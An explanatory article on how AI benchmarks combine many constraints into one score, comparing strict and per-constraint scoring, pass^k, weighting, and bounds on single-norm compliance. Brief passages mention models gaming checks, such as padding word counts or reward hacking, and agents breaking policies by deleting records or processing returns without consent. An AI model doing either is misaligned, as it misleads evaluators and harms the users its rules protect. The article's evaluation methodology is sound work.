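# Scoring AI models on many constraints at once: what all-or-nothing compliance scores measure

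## What does it mean to require that every constraint hold?

People who test AI language models often grade them all or nothing. A request comes with several conditions, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Researchers grade this way to test whether models follow instructions about length and format, and whether AI agents (models that act through software tools) follow a company's policies or a set of safety rules.

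Suppose a pharmacy chain tells its chat assistant to answer in at most 80 words, include the phone number of the nearest branch, avoid medical jargon, and never state a dose for a child under two. A parent writes that a fourteen-month-old has a fever and asks which syrup would help. Each of the chain's instructions is a constraint, meaning one checkable requirement on a response or on an agent's actions. The rule about doses is also a norm, a standing rule that the assistant should keep in every conversation, and it applies to this request. Breaking that rule is more serious than exceeding the word limit, because a wrong dose can injure a child.

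A tester sends the same request to Model A five times and marks the replies.

| Reply from Model A | At most 80 words | Phone number | No jargon | No dose for under-twos | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 5 | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

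Two of the five replies keep all four constraints, so the strict score is 40%. Seventeen of the 20 individual verdicts are passes, so the per-constraint score is 85%.

Model B gets the same request five times. Three of its replies are perfect, but the other two each run past 80 words, leave out the phone number and state a dose. Its strict score is 60%, and its per-constraint score is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Model B does better than Model A on the strict score and worse on the per-constraint score. A reply fails the strict score whether it breaks one constraint or several, and Model B's six failures are in only two replies, while Model A's three failures are spread over three.

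You can't tell from either score which model stated a dose. Model B did so twice and Model A never did. If all three of Model A's failures had been for stating a dose, one in each of the same three replies, both of its scores would be the same.

Such reversals also appear in published results. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 single requests in Brazilian Portuguese, each with one to four constraints. One large Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched on scored 84.0% on the strict measure and 87.7% per constraint, while the non-reasoning version scored 79.5% and 89.4%. As in the pharmacy example, this happened because the reasoning version failed fewer requests but broke more constraints in each failed reply. From the number of requests at each difficulty level, one can work out that it broke between 1.5 and 1.7 constraints per failed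 reply on average, and the other version only a little over one.

### The two formulas

Let $v_{ij}$ be the verdict on constraint $j$ in response $i$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let $K_i$ be the number of constraints on response $i$, and $N$ the number of responses. Then

$$\text{strict score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K_i}v_{ij},\qquad \text{per-constraint score}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i}v_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_i}.$$

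The strict score multiplies the constraint results for each reply, so a single failure reduces that reply's score to zero. Model A's second reply gets 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, the same score as a reply that fails all four constraints. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula's result the task-level pass rate, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conjunctive grading" for the formula.

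The per-constraint score is easy to confuse with a similar one. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of constraints kept within each response, then averages those shares. The two scores agree if every response has the same number of constraints, as in the pharmacy table, but can differ otherwise. If a model keeps the only constraint on one request and six of the nine on another, pooling all the verdicts gives 7 out of 10, or 70%. Averaging the two shares gives 83%, because the single constraint on the first request counts as much as all nine on the second.

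The usual case for the strict score is practical. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues argue that a single violation often makes a response unusable when it has to follow a fixed legal template, be read by another program, or meet safety constraints that work as hard exclusions. That seems right for a file that will not load, but less obviously so for the pharmacy's 90-word reply.

### Verdicts by program and by judge

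For some constraints, a short program can determine $v_{ij}$ by counting the words in the reply or searching for the phone number, and it gives the same verdict every time. Bonás and colleagues built their whole benchmark from 59 types of constraint that a program can verify. They left out instructions such as "use formal register" because no word list would cover every case. They acknowledge that a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel could pass by writing the Portuguese word for "summary" eighty times.

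Programs can also grade agents, because an agent's actions leave traces. Li and colleagues compare the records in a simulated company's database before and after the agent's work, so an agent that changes the wrong customer's booking fails even if its closing message reads well. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests agents working under long company handbooks, also checks for both required and prohibited actions.

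A program is of little use for checking "no medical jargon", so testers use a judge, a language model that decides whether a constraint holds. The judge's instructions can be very simple. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, the judge receives one answer and one constraint, may reason first, and must end with a yes or a no. The pharmacy's dose rule probably needs a judge too, because a program that searches for figures in milligrams would miss "half a spoonful".

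Judges can check constraints that programs cannot, but they add another source of variation to the scores. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, and a model's strict score varied by an average of 7.1 percentage points depending on the judge.

Some responses neither clearly meet nor clearly fail a constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of the judges themselves, uses reference labels of "yes", "partial" and "no" for each constraint. The formulas above allow only 1 or 0, so whoever applies them must decide beforehand how to score a response that gives the phone number with one digit missing. Under strict scoring, that decision can determine whether the whole response passes.

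### All constraints, all turns, all trials

So far "all" has meant all the constraints on one response. A tester can also demand that every turn of a conversation pass, or that every repeated attempt at a task succeed. Reports do not always specify which of these a headline figure refers to.

Bonás and colleagues ran 100 three-turn conversations in which each turn added a constraint and the earlier ones stayed in force. They checked the first reply against one constraint, the second against two and the third against three, and a conversation passed only if all six verdicts were passes. At each turn, between 83% and 87% of replies from GPT-5.2 in its default setting passed, but only 73% of its whole conversations did. A multi-turn test doesn't have to count every turn. Xu and colleagues also spread constraints over a conversation, but they grade only the final response, so mistakes in earlier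 replies don't lower a model's score.

Repeated trials matter because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Two measures with confusingly similar names are in common use. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which credits pass^k to an earlier agent benchmark called τ-bench, gives the estimates for a task with c successes in n trials:

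$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Each model's five replies in the pharmacy table can be treated as five trials, which make ten possible pairs. For Model A, seven pairs contain at least one fully compliant reply and one pair contains two, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1. For Model B, the figures are 0.9 and 0.3. With k = 5, both models have a pass@5 of 1 and a pass^5 of 0. The estimates assume that each trial starts afresh, because an agent that has already cancelled the order on its first attempt faces a different task on its second.

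Requiring every attempt to succeed can lower a model's score substantially. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a reservation or granting an employee access to software. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts, and Kimi-K3 in 57.37%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.53% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on 17.60%, which widened the gap between them from about 9 percentage points to about 30.

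The fall to 47.53% is surprisingly small in one respect. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 3 tasks in 10,000. It did so on 241 of the 507. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in the remaining tasks. Its average success rate describes hardly any individual task well, so an operator would want to know which tasks account for the failures.

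### Two meanings of "reliability"

Much of the writing on repeated trials is about "reliability" in the engineering sense. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, defines it as reproducible success when an agent repeats the same task. For a single norm, the relevant quantity is the compliance rate, the probability that a model keeps that norm under stated conditions. Model B kept the dose rule in three out of five replies, so a very rough estimate of its compliance rate on this request is 60%.

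*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from compliance. Consistency on each task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets the same perfect 1 as an agent that always succeeds. Compliance is a strict score, the share of tasks in which a judge finds no violation of any listed constraint. The paper also keeps safety out of its overall average, on the ground that averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

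The other meaning of "reliability" comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or anxiety, from people's answers to questions. Livingston (2018) explains in *Test Reliability* that test scores are reliable to the extent that they stay consistent across different occasions, editions of the test or raters. "Score reliability" is the better term for this meaning because it avoids confusion with the other.

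Reliability theory assumes that a score would come out somewhat differently if one measured again. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a person's true score as the average over such repetitions, and measurement error as the difference between that average and the observed score. A reliability coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, calculates that at a coefficient of 0.80, at least a fifth of the variation is random. Lee and Harris stress that a repetition has no single correct definition. For an AI model, it might mean sampling new replies to the same requests, writing new requests, or changing the judge, and each choice gives a different coefficient.

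A group of models can have a high compliance rate and low score reliability, or the reverse. If ten models each keep the dose rule 99% of the time and each is tested on 100 requests, their scores will differ by a point or two through luck alone. The score reliability is zero because there are no real differences to detect. If three other models keep the rule 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, no pharmacy should use any of them, but their scores can still be very reliable. With 1,000 requests each, the variance between their true rates is 600 squared percentage points and the error variance is about 2, so the score reliability is above 0.99.

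*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such a coefficient is easy to misread. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-element checklists, then computed a standard reliability coefficient for tests with right-or-wrong items. The judge's verdicts gave 0.5223 and error-free reference verdicts on the same answers gave 0.5231, so the judge's figure isn't evidence that the judge was mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Kline says more generally that reliability is a property of scores in a particular sample, not of a test itself.

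### A response as a reading passage

People who design school tests have long had to deal with something very like a response with many constraints. In a reading test, pupils often answer a group of questions, which psychometricians call a testlet, about one passage. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, a paper on the statistics of testlets, explains that it would waste a pupil's time to work through a long text for a single question. The drawback is that the answers are related. A pupil who misunderstands the passage may get four questions wrong for that one reason. *The interactive reading task* traces this link to the passage, where the pieces of information that answer different questions are interrelated.

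A model given several constraints is like a pupil taking a test, with each constraint as a question. Four verdicts on one response are all based on the same text, so they may carry less information than four verdicts on four separate responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the criteria for a single AI response as test items and checks whether the verdicts still depend on each other after accounting for the response's quality.

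The comparison with a reading test is imperfect because a model writes the text it is graded on, while pupils all read the same passage, written by someone else. The verdicts on a model's reply could therefore be more strongly correlated than those in a reading test, since one early choice in the writing can affect several constraints. A reply that discusses doses for toddlers is likely to exceed 80 words and may well end before giving the phone number, which would be enough to produce Model B's two bad replies.

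## How do current benchmarks combine their constraints?

The usual starting point is IFEval, a benchmark from Google. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) assembled 541 requests, each with one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They reported both scores defined above, calling the strict score prompt-level accuracy and the per-constraint score instruction-level accuracy. GPT-4 reached 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level.

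Benchmarks also use the word "strict" to describe how a reply is checked. In IFEval, a strict verdict is based on the reply exactly as written, while a loose verdict allows for some extra formatting or text around the answer. To reach a loose verdict, the program makes eight versions of the reply by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line and the last line in every combination, including none. The constraint counts as met if any version satisfies it. A correct answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" can then pass, but so can an 85-word reply to a request for at most 80 words, if its last line has at least five words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose scores as a complement to the strict ones.

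A loose prompt-level score is still all or nothing, but a reply can pass even when no single version of it meets every constraint. Suppose the pharmacy wants at most 80 words and a last line that reads "Call us any time." An 83-word reply ending with that line passes the word limit because the program also checks a version without the last line, which has 79 words. It passes the other constraint with the line in place.

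IFEval therefore yields four figures for each model. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, give all four for GPT-4.1:

| GPT-4.1 on IFEval | Strict verdicts | Loose verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole requests | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| Individual constraints | 91.1% | 93.2% |

Ignoring extra text and formatting around the answer raises the whole-request score by 3.4 points, about as much as counting constraints separately does. An "IFEval score" reported without further detail could be any of four figures, because scoring can be strict or lenient and can count whole requests or individual constraints. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) lists IFEval's rule as "average" in a comparison table, which omits the all-or-nothing score. Scores on tests of this kind also have little room left to rise. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on had a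 strict score of 98.5% on the Portuguese requests that Bonás and colleagues modelled on IFEval.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises difficulty by adding constraints one at a time to a plain request, up to five. For example, a request for five film recommendations is first limited to Chinese films, then to Chinese films released before 1990. At each level, the paper reports a hard satisfaction rate, which is the strict score, and a soft satisfaction rate, which is the per-constraint score. The two rates are equal at level 1, where there is only one constraint, and GPT-4 scored 84.7% on both. By level 5, its hard rate had fallen to 61.9% and its soft rate to 72.3%.

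Their third measure counts how many levels a model passes in a row, starting from level 1. GPT-4 averaged 3.3. A model that fails level 2 and then passes levels 3, 4 and 5 scores only 1. When GPT-4 failed a level, it failed every higher level only 42.2% of the time. The measure therefore ignores many later passes, and a failure at level 2 lowers the score far more than a failure at level 5.

### Constraints that people write

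Constraints that a program can check leave out much of what users ask for. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the all-or-nothing rule, but human experts wrote its 1,645 requests, each with its own rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. The benchmark includes only requests on which a model had already failed. A judge checks each criterion separately.

With hand-written rubrics, the strict score has the advantage that, unlike a per-constraint score, it doesn't depend on how finely the rubric's author divides the request. Two authors may well divide it differently. One rubric that He and colleagues print has seven criteria for a list of hikes, and one of them asks for headers that are bold, italic and underlined. The headers in the reply were only bold, so the annotator marked that criterion "no" and the other six "yes", for a score of 86%. If bold, italic and underlined had been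 separate criteria, the same reply would have met seven out of nine, or 78%, and still failed the strict score.

He et al. publish strict scores for three categories of request but no per-criterion scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both kinds of score for one of those categories, so anyone who runs the benchmark can do the same.

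The scoring rule can also serve as a training target. He et al. trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a reward for meeting the whole rubric, and separately with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward produced the higher average on their benchmark, 58.1% against 53.6%, which is not very surprising because the benchmark also uses the all-or-nothing rule. On multi-turn requests, however, the proportional reward did better, 64.4% against 56.4%.

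### Checks that depend on other checks

A simple count can reward a reply for the details of a wrong answer. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built a benchmark called ComplexBench to deal with this. Some of its requests are chains, in which the model has to finish one task before it starts the next. Others are selections, in which a condition decides which set of instructions applies. Each request has a list of yes-or-no checks, and a check earns credit only if it passes and every check it depends on passes too:

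$$r'_q = r_q\prod_{p\in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Here $r_q$ is the plain verdict on check $q$, and $\mathrm{Dep}(q)$ is the set of checks that $q$ depends on. In a chain, every check on a later task depends on the checks on the task before it. In a selection, the checks on a set of instructions depend on whether the model chose the right set. The final score is the mean of $r'_q$ over all checks from all requests.

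Suppose the pharmacy's instructions include a condition based on the child's age. If the child is under two, the assistant should refer the parent to the nearest branch in at most 80 words, include the phone number and give no dose. Otherwise, it should recommend a syrup. It should avoid jargon in both cases. Three different replies to the parent of the fourteen-month-old each fail one check.

| Check | Depends on | Reply that recommends a syrup | Reply of 95 words | Reply that states a dose |
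|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refers the parent to the branch | – | fail | pass | pass |
| 2. At most 80 words | 1 | pass, no credit | fail | pass |
| 3. Phone number | 1 | pass, no credit | pass | pass |
| 4. No dose | 1 | pass, no credit | pass | fail |
| 5. No jargon | – | pass | pass | pass |
| **Flat average** | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Strict score** | | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score with dependencies** | | 20% | 80% | 80% |

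The reply that recommends a syrup is short, includes the phone number and states no dose, but it is the wrong kind of reply. Under dependency scoring, only its lack of jargon still counts, so it gets 1 out of 5. The flat average and the strict score each rate it the same as a referral that runs 15 words over the limit. Dependencies never change a strict score, because a reply that fails any check already fails overall.

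Dependencies act as weights. A reply loses four fifths of the marks for failing check 1 and one fifth for failing any other check. These weights reflect the logic of the request, not how harmful each failure is, so the reply that states a dose for a toddler loses no more than the one that is too long.

Wen and colleagues had people compare 500 pairs of responses. Scores that used the dependencies agreed with the human verdict on 61.4% of pairs, compared with 57.4% for scores that didn't. That net gain of 20 pairs is some evidence, but not a lot, that the dependencies bring scores closer to human judgment.

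ComplexBench also has a stricter test for selections. Wen and colleagues group versions of a request that differ in which instructions apply, and a group passes only if the model gets every check right on every version. The pharmacy's assistant would have to respond correctly for both a toddler and a five-year-old, so it couldn't pass by referring everyone to the branch. On requests with nested conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of groups.

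### Priorities and weights

CFBench, a set of 1,000 requests in Chinese, comes closer to a ranking by importance, because its annotators label each requirement as primary or secondary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, report the strict score, the average share of constraints kept within each response, and a "priority satisfaction rate". That name suggests a weighted average, but the rate is a share of passes. A response fails if it breaks any primary requirement. Otherwise it gets

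$$0.5+0.5A,$$

where $A$ is the share of secondary requirements that it keeps, and it passes if the result is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues say they based this threshold on user feedback.

To meet the threshold, a response has to satisfy more than 60% of its secondary requirements. If it has one or two, it can't break any, so the rule is the same as the strict score. With three, four or five it can break one, and with six it can break two. CFBench requests have 4.24 constraints on average, of which 1.84 are primary, so in many of them a response can't break any secondary requirement.

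This rule reverses the ranking of the pharmacy's two models from the previous section. Suppose the dose rule is primary and the other three constraints are secondary. Each of Model A's three faulty replies broke one secondary constraint, so each scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83 and passes. Model A rises from its strict score of 40% to 100%, while Model B stays at 60% because two of its replies stated a dose. The new ranking seems much closer to what a pharmacy would want, but it depends on which constraints the annotator labels as primary. If the word limit were primary too, Model A would fall back to 40%. Its two long replies would fail outright, and its reply with jargon would break one of only two secondary constraints and score 0.75, which is too low to pass.

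Hong and colleagues report a strict score of 61% and a priority satisfaction rate of 70% for GPT-4.1 on CFBench. Any response that meets every constraint also passes the priority rule, so the 9-point gap is the share of responses with only minor failures. The remaining 30% of responses broke a primary requirement or too many secondary ones, and the rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

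*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a true weighted average. Models draft documents under as many as 80 constraints, compared with a maximum of 20 in MOSAIC, another 2026 benchmark. Following the requested outline makes up only 10% of the score, so a model can't do well by producing tidy headings with nothing useful under them. Kimi K3 averaged 0.90 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.84. If a document has 80 constraints of roughly equal weight, breaking one lowers the score by little more than one point in a hundred, whatever that constraint was for.

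### Task success without a violation

Benchmarks for agents also need a way to combine completing the task with obeying the rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives web-browsing agents 375 office tasks with 3,057 policy checks, such as whether the agent asks the user before deleting a customer record. Its main measure, completion under policy, gives an agent credit for a task only if it finishes the task and violates no policy. Three agents, all running on the older model GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of tasks on average and 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation.

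Completion under policy gives an agent zero whenever it fails its task, whether it deleted a record without asking or ran into an error, reported it and stopped. The score therefore doesn't measure how often an agent breaks rules, so Levy and colleagues also publish a "risk ratio" for each of six groups of policies. This ratio is the number of violations divided by the number of policies in the group, and it includes failed tasks. The breakdown matters for an agent like WebVoyager, which completed 12.8% of tasks and 10.3% under policy. They explain that the gap is small because the agent seldom got far enough for the policies to apply.

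A partial version of the measure gives credit if the agent passes any of a task's success checks, again with no violation. Allowing partial success but not partial compliance seems sensible where the policies guard against harm, since half a report may be useful, while an unauthorised deletion can do harm even if it is only half completed.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, includes checks for forbidden actions and unwanted side effects in its strict success measure and also reports those checks separately. Response time and cost do not affect whether an agent passes.

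### Success on every trial

τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, has two layers of "all". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In a single trial, the agent passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the information the customer needed. The outer layer is pass^k, averaged over tasks.

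Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench could process a return without getting the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. A perfect pass^k would therefore not show that the agent kept every rule. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds some checks on conduct. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), success there requires the agent to produce the correct final database and satisfy a set of assertions written in ordinary language.

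*T1-Bench* (2026) uses the same two layers with k = 3, but to pass a single trial, the agent must make every expected tool call, with every expected parameter and output. This part of the rule catches missing calls but not extra ones, so an agent that makes every expected call and some unnecessary ones can still pass.

A benchmark can require an agent to satisfy every constraint but still let it fail some attempts. In their main figures, Levy and colleagues count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. Their best agent completed 20% of tasks while following policy by that count, but only 5% when all three attempts had to succeed.

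*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing the all-trials score by the single-trial score. For the 20-attempt office tasks in the previous section, this ratio is 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3. Like the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, the ratio needs to be reported with a success rate.

### The rules side by side

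Benchmarks that publish results more detailed than whole-response scores mostly break them down by category of constraint. The risk ratio for user consent in ST-WebAgentBench comes closest to a figure for a single norm, because all the policies in that group come from one template about asking the user first.

| Rule | What it aggregates | Is one failure fatal? | Are constraints weighted? | Are per-constraint results published? |
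|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompt level (Zhou and colleagues) | Constraints in a request | Yes | No | Yes, overall and by category |
| IFEval, instruction level (Zhou and colleagues) | All constraints, pooled | No | No | Yes, overall and by category |
| FollowBench, hard rate (Jiang and colleagues) | Constraints in a request, at each level | Yes | No | Yes, as a soft rate at each level |
| FollowBench, levels in a row (Jiang and colleagues) | Levels passed, starting from level 1 | Yes, for all higher levels | In effect, towards early levels | Yes, as above |
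| ComplexBench (Wen and colleagues) | All checks, pooled, after dependencies | Only for checks that depend on it | In effect, by position in the request | Yes, by type |
| CFBench, priority rate (Zhang and colleagues) | Primary and secondary requirements in a request | Yes if primary, sometimes if secondary | By two priority levels | Yes, as an overall rate |
| AdvancedIF (He and colleagues) | Rubric criteria for a response | Yes | No | No, only strict scores by category of request |
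| LIFT-Bench (Goldstein and colleagues) | Constraints in a document | No | Yes, 10% outline and 90% the rest | Yes, by type |
| ST-WebAgentBench, completion under policy (Levy and colleagues) | Task success and all policies | Yes | No | Yes, as violations in six groups |
| τ-bench, pass^k (Yao and colleagues) | Database and message checks, over k trials | Yes | No | No rate for single policy rules |

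## What does a strict score say about any single norm?

Most of the benchmarks in the table above don't publish scores for individual norms. A pharmacy that cares about one rule may have only a score for whole responses, but it can calculate how much that score implies about the rule.

Suppose the pharmacy has three norms for replies about babies: state no dose, answer in the parent's own language, and don't recommend a rival chain's products. Its assistant keeps each norm in 90 out of 100 replies. The number of replies that keep all three depends on how the 30 breaches overlap. If the same ten replies break all three norms, 90 replies pass. If every breach is in a different reply, 70 pass. If breaches of the three norms are independent, the expected pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. This product of the compliance rates is the independence prediction.

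### Bounds on the strict score

The same reasoning works for any number of norms. Let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the compliance rates of $k$ norms that apply to every response, and let $S$ be the strict score. Then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j-(k-1)\Big)\ \le\ S\ \le\ \min_j p_j .$$

The upper bound holds because a fully compliant response keeps every norm, including the one the model breaks most often. The model breaks norm $j$ in a share $1-p_j$ of responses, so the share of responses that break at least one norm is at most the sum of these shares, $k-\sum p_j$. It equals that sum when no response breaks more than one norm. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the lower bound, with a floor of zero because a share can't be negative.

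Statisticians call these the Fréchet or Boole–Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet and George Boole. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because some pattern of failures produces each extreme. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, shows this by drawing events as layers over a line from 0 to 1 and rearranging the layers until they overlap as much or as little as possible. His results also cover more lenient pass rules. If a reply needed to keep only two of the pharmacy's three norms, between 85% and 100% of replies would pass, because each failing reply would need at least two breaches and 30 breaches could therefore fail at most 15 replies.

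The bounds are often far apart, especially when there are many norms.

| Norms | Compliance rate of each | Lowest possible strict score | Independence prediction | Highest possible strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 81.8% | 99% |

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply the bounds to chains of AI agents that must all succeed. They point out that the lower bound is zero whenever the average rate is at most $1-1/k$. With 20 norms that threshold is 95%, so a model could keep each norm 95% of the time and never produce a fully compliant response. When the rates are very high, the independence prediction lies just above the lower bound, so a strict score can be well above the prediction but only slightly below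 it.

Knowing how often each pair of norms fails together narrows the range. Suppose any two of the pharmacy's norms fail independently, so that each pair fails together in 1% of replies. The strict score is then $1-0.30+0.03-t$, where $t$ is the share of replies that break all three norms. Since $t$ is between 0 and 1%, the strict score is between 72% and 73%, compared with 70% to 90% before. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives the corresponding lower bound for any number of events.

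Pairwise success rates don't always determine how often all the agents succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, where every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three could succeed together anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5% of the time.

### From the strict score back to one norm

A pharmacy reading a benchmark report instead knows the strict score and wants the compliance rate for the dose rule. If the strict score is 70%, the upper bound implies that the assistant keeps each norm at least 70% of the time. The rate for any particular norm could be as high as 100%, but the failure rates of the three norms must add up to at least 30%.

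Here are two models that both score 70%. They each answer 100 parents of babies, and no reply breaks more than one norm.

| Result in 100 replies | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| States a dose | 30 | 10 |
| Answers in the wrong language | 0 | 10 |
| Recommends a rival's products | 0 | 10 |
| Keeps all three norms | 70 | 70 |
| **Strict score** | 70% | 70% |
| **Per-constraint score** | 90% | 90% |

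Model C states a dose three times as often as Model D. Over 10,000 such conversations, that would be about 3,000 doses instead of 1,000. The two models also need different fixes. A filter that catches doses would bring Model C to a perfect score, but Model D would still fail a fifth of the time.

The per-constraint score can't raise the minimum compliance rate for a single norm. Every failed response contains at least one breach, and each one could breach the dose rule, with any other breaches spread over the remaining norms. So with a strict score of 70%, the dose rule's compliance rate could be as low as 70%, whatever the per-constraint score is.

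Even this weak minimum assumes that the norm applies to every response. If it applies to only a share $w$ of them, the most one can conclude about its compliance rate $p$ is

$$p\ \ge\ \max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-S}{w}\Big).$$

Suppose one in ten of the pharmacy's test requests is about a child under two. An assistant with a strict score of 90% could have stated a dose in every reply to those requests and answered all the others perfectly.

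This is close to normal in a benchmark with many kinds of constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFEval has 25 types of constraint and an average of 1.54 constraints per request, so a type appears in about 6% of requests on average. Taken alone, GPT-4.1's strict score of 87.8% is compatible with the model breaking a type that common every time. It very probably doesn't, but the evidence for that has to come from IFEval's results by category.

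### Why the k-th root doesn't recover a typical rate

Taking the cube root of a strict score on three norms can't reliably recover the compliance rate for each norm. If the score is 70%, the cube root of 0.70 gives an estimate of 88.8% per norm. That is nearly right for Model D, but Model C follows the dose rule 70% of the time and the other two norms always. If a third model broke all three norms in the same 30 replies, its rate for each would be 70%, almost 19 points below the estimate.

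The error mostly runs in one direction. For a given strict score, the average compliance rate of the $k$ norms must satisfy

$$S\ \le\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\ \le\ 1-\frac{1-S}{k}.$$

With ten norms and a strict score of 50%, the average compliance rate per norm could be anything from 50%, if every failed response breaks all ten norms, to 95%, if each breaks exactly one. The tenth root of the strict score is 93.3%, so as an estimate of that average it could be up to 43.3 percentage points too high but at most 1.7 points too low.

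The method fails even when the failures are independent, because the root of a product is a geometric mean, which can combine one poor rate with several perfect ones. If Model C kept the dose rule 70% of the time at random and never broke the other two, its failures would be statistically independent, and the cube root would still be 88.8%.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always follows all ten norms on the easy half of a test, and follows each norm with 50% probability on the hard half, independently of the others. It passes every easy request and about one hard request in a thousand, so its strict score is almost exactly 50%. Taking the tenth root again gives an estimate of 93.3% compliance per norm, but the actual average is 75%.

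A compliance rate also depends on what else the model has to do. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, studied this by adding instructions to a fixed task, up to ten for a piece of writing and up to six for a short program. They tried to predict strict scores by multiplying the rates for individual instructions. For ten writing instructions, their predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when each rate came from requests with only that instruction, but by only 2 points when the rates came from requests with ten instructions.

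In the programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, stayed within a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five other rules. Its strict score on those six-rule requests could therefore be at most 2%. The sixth root of 2% is 52%, which matches neither of the model's rates for the line-length rule.

### A model from educational testing

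Psychometricians have a similar problem when one right-or-wrong question calls for several skills. To find the price of a jacket that costs three quarters of £80 and then drops by 10%, a pupil needs both fractions and percentages. A wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. Psychometricians use statistical models called cognitive diagnosis models to infer which skills each pupil has from the pattern of answers across many questions.

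A popular one is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". A pupil who has all the skills a question requires should get it right, and a pupil who lacks any of them should get it wrong, apart from slips and lucky guesses. In Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, the model has the following ingredients. Let $\alpha_m$ be 1 if the pupil has skill $m$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{jm}$ be 1 if question $j$ requires that skill and 0 otherwise. The table of all the $q_{jm}$ is the Q-matrix. With $M$ skills,

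$$\xi_j=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m^{\,q_{jm}},\qquad P(\text{question } j \text{ right})=(1-s_j)^{\xi_j}\,g_j^{\,1-\xi_j}.$$

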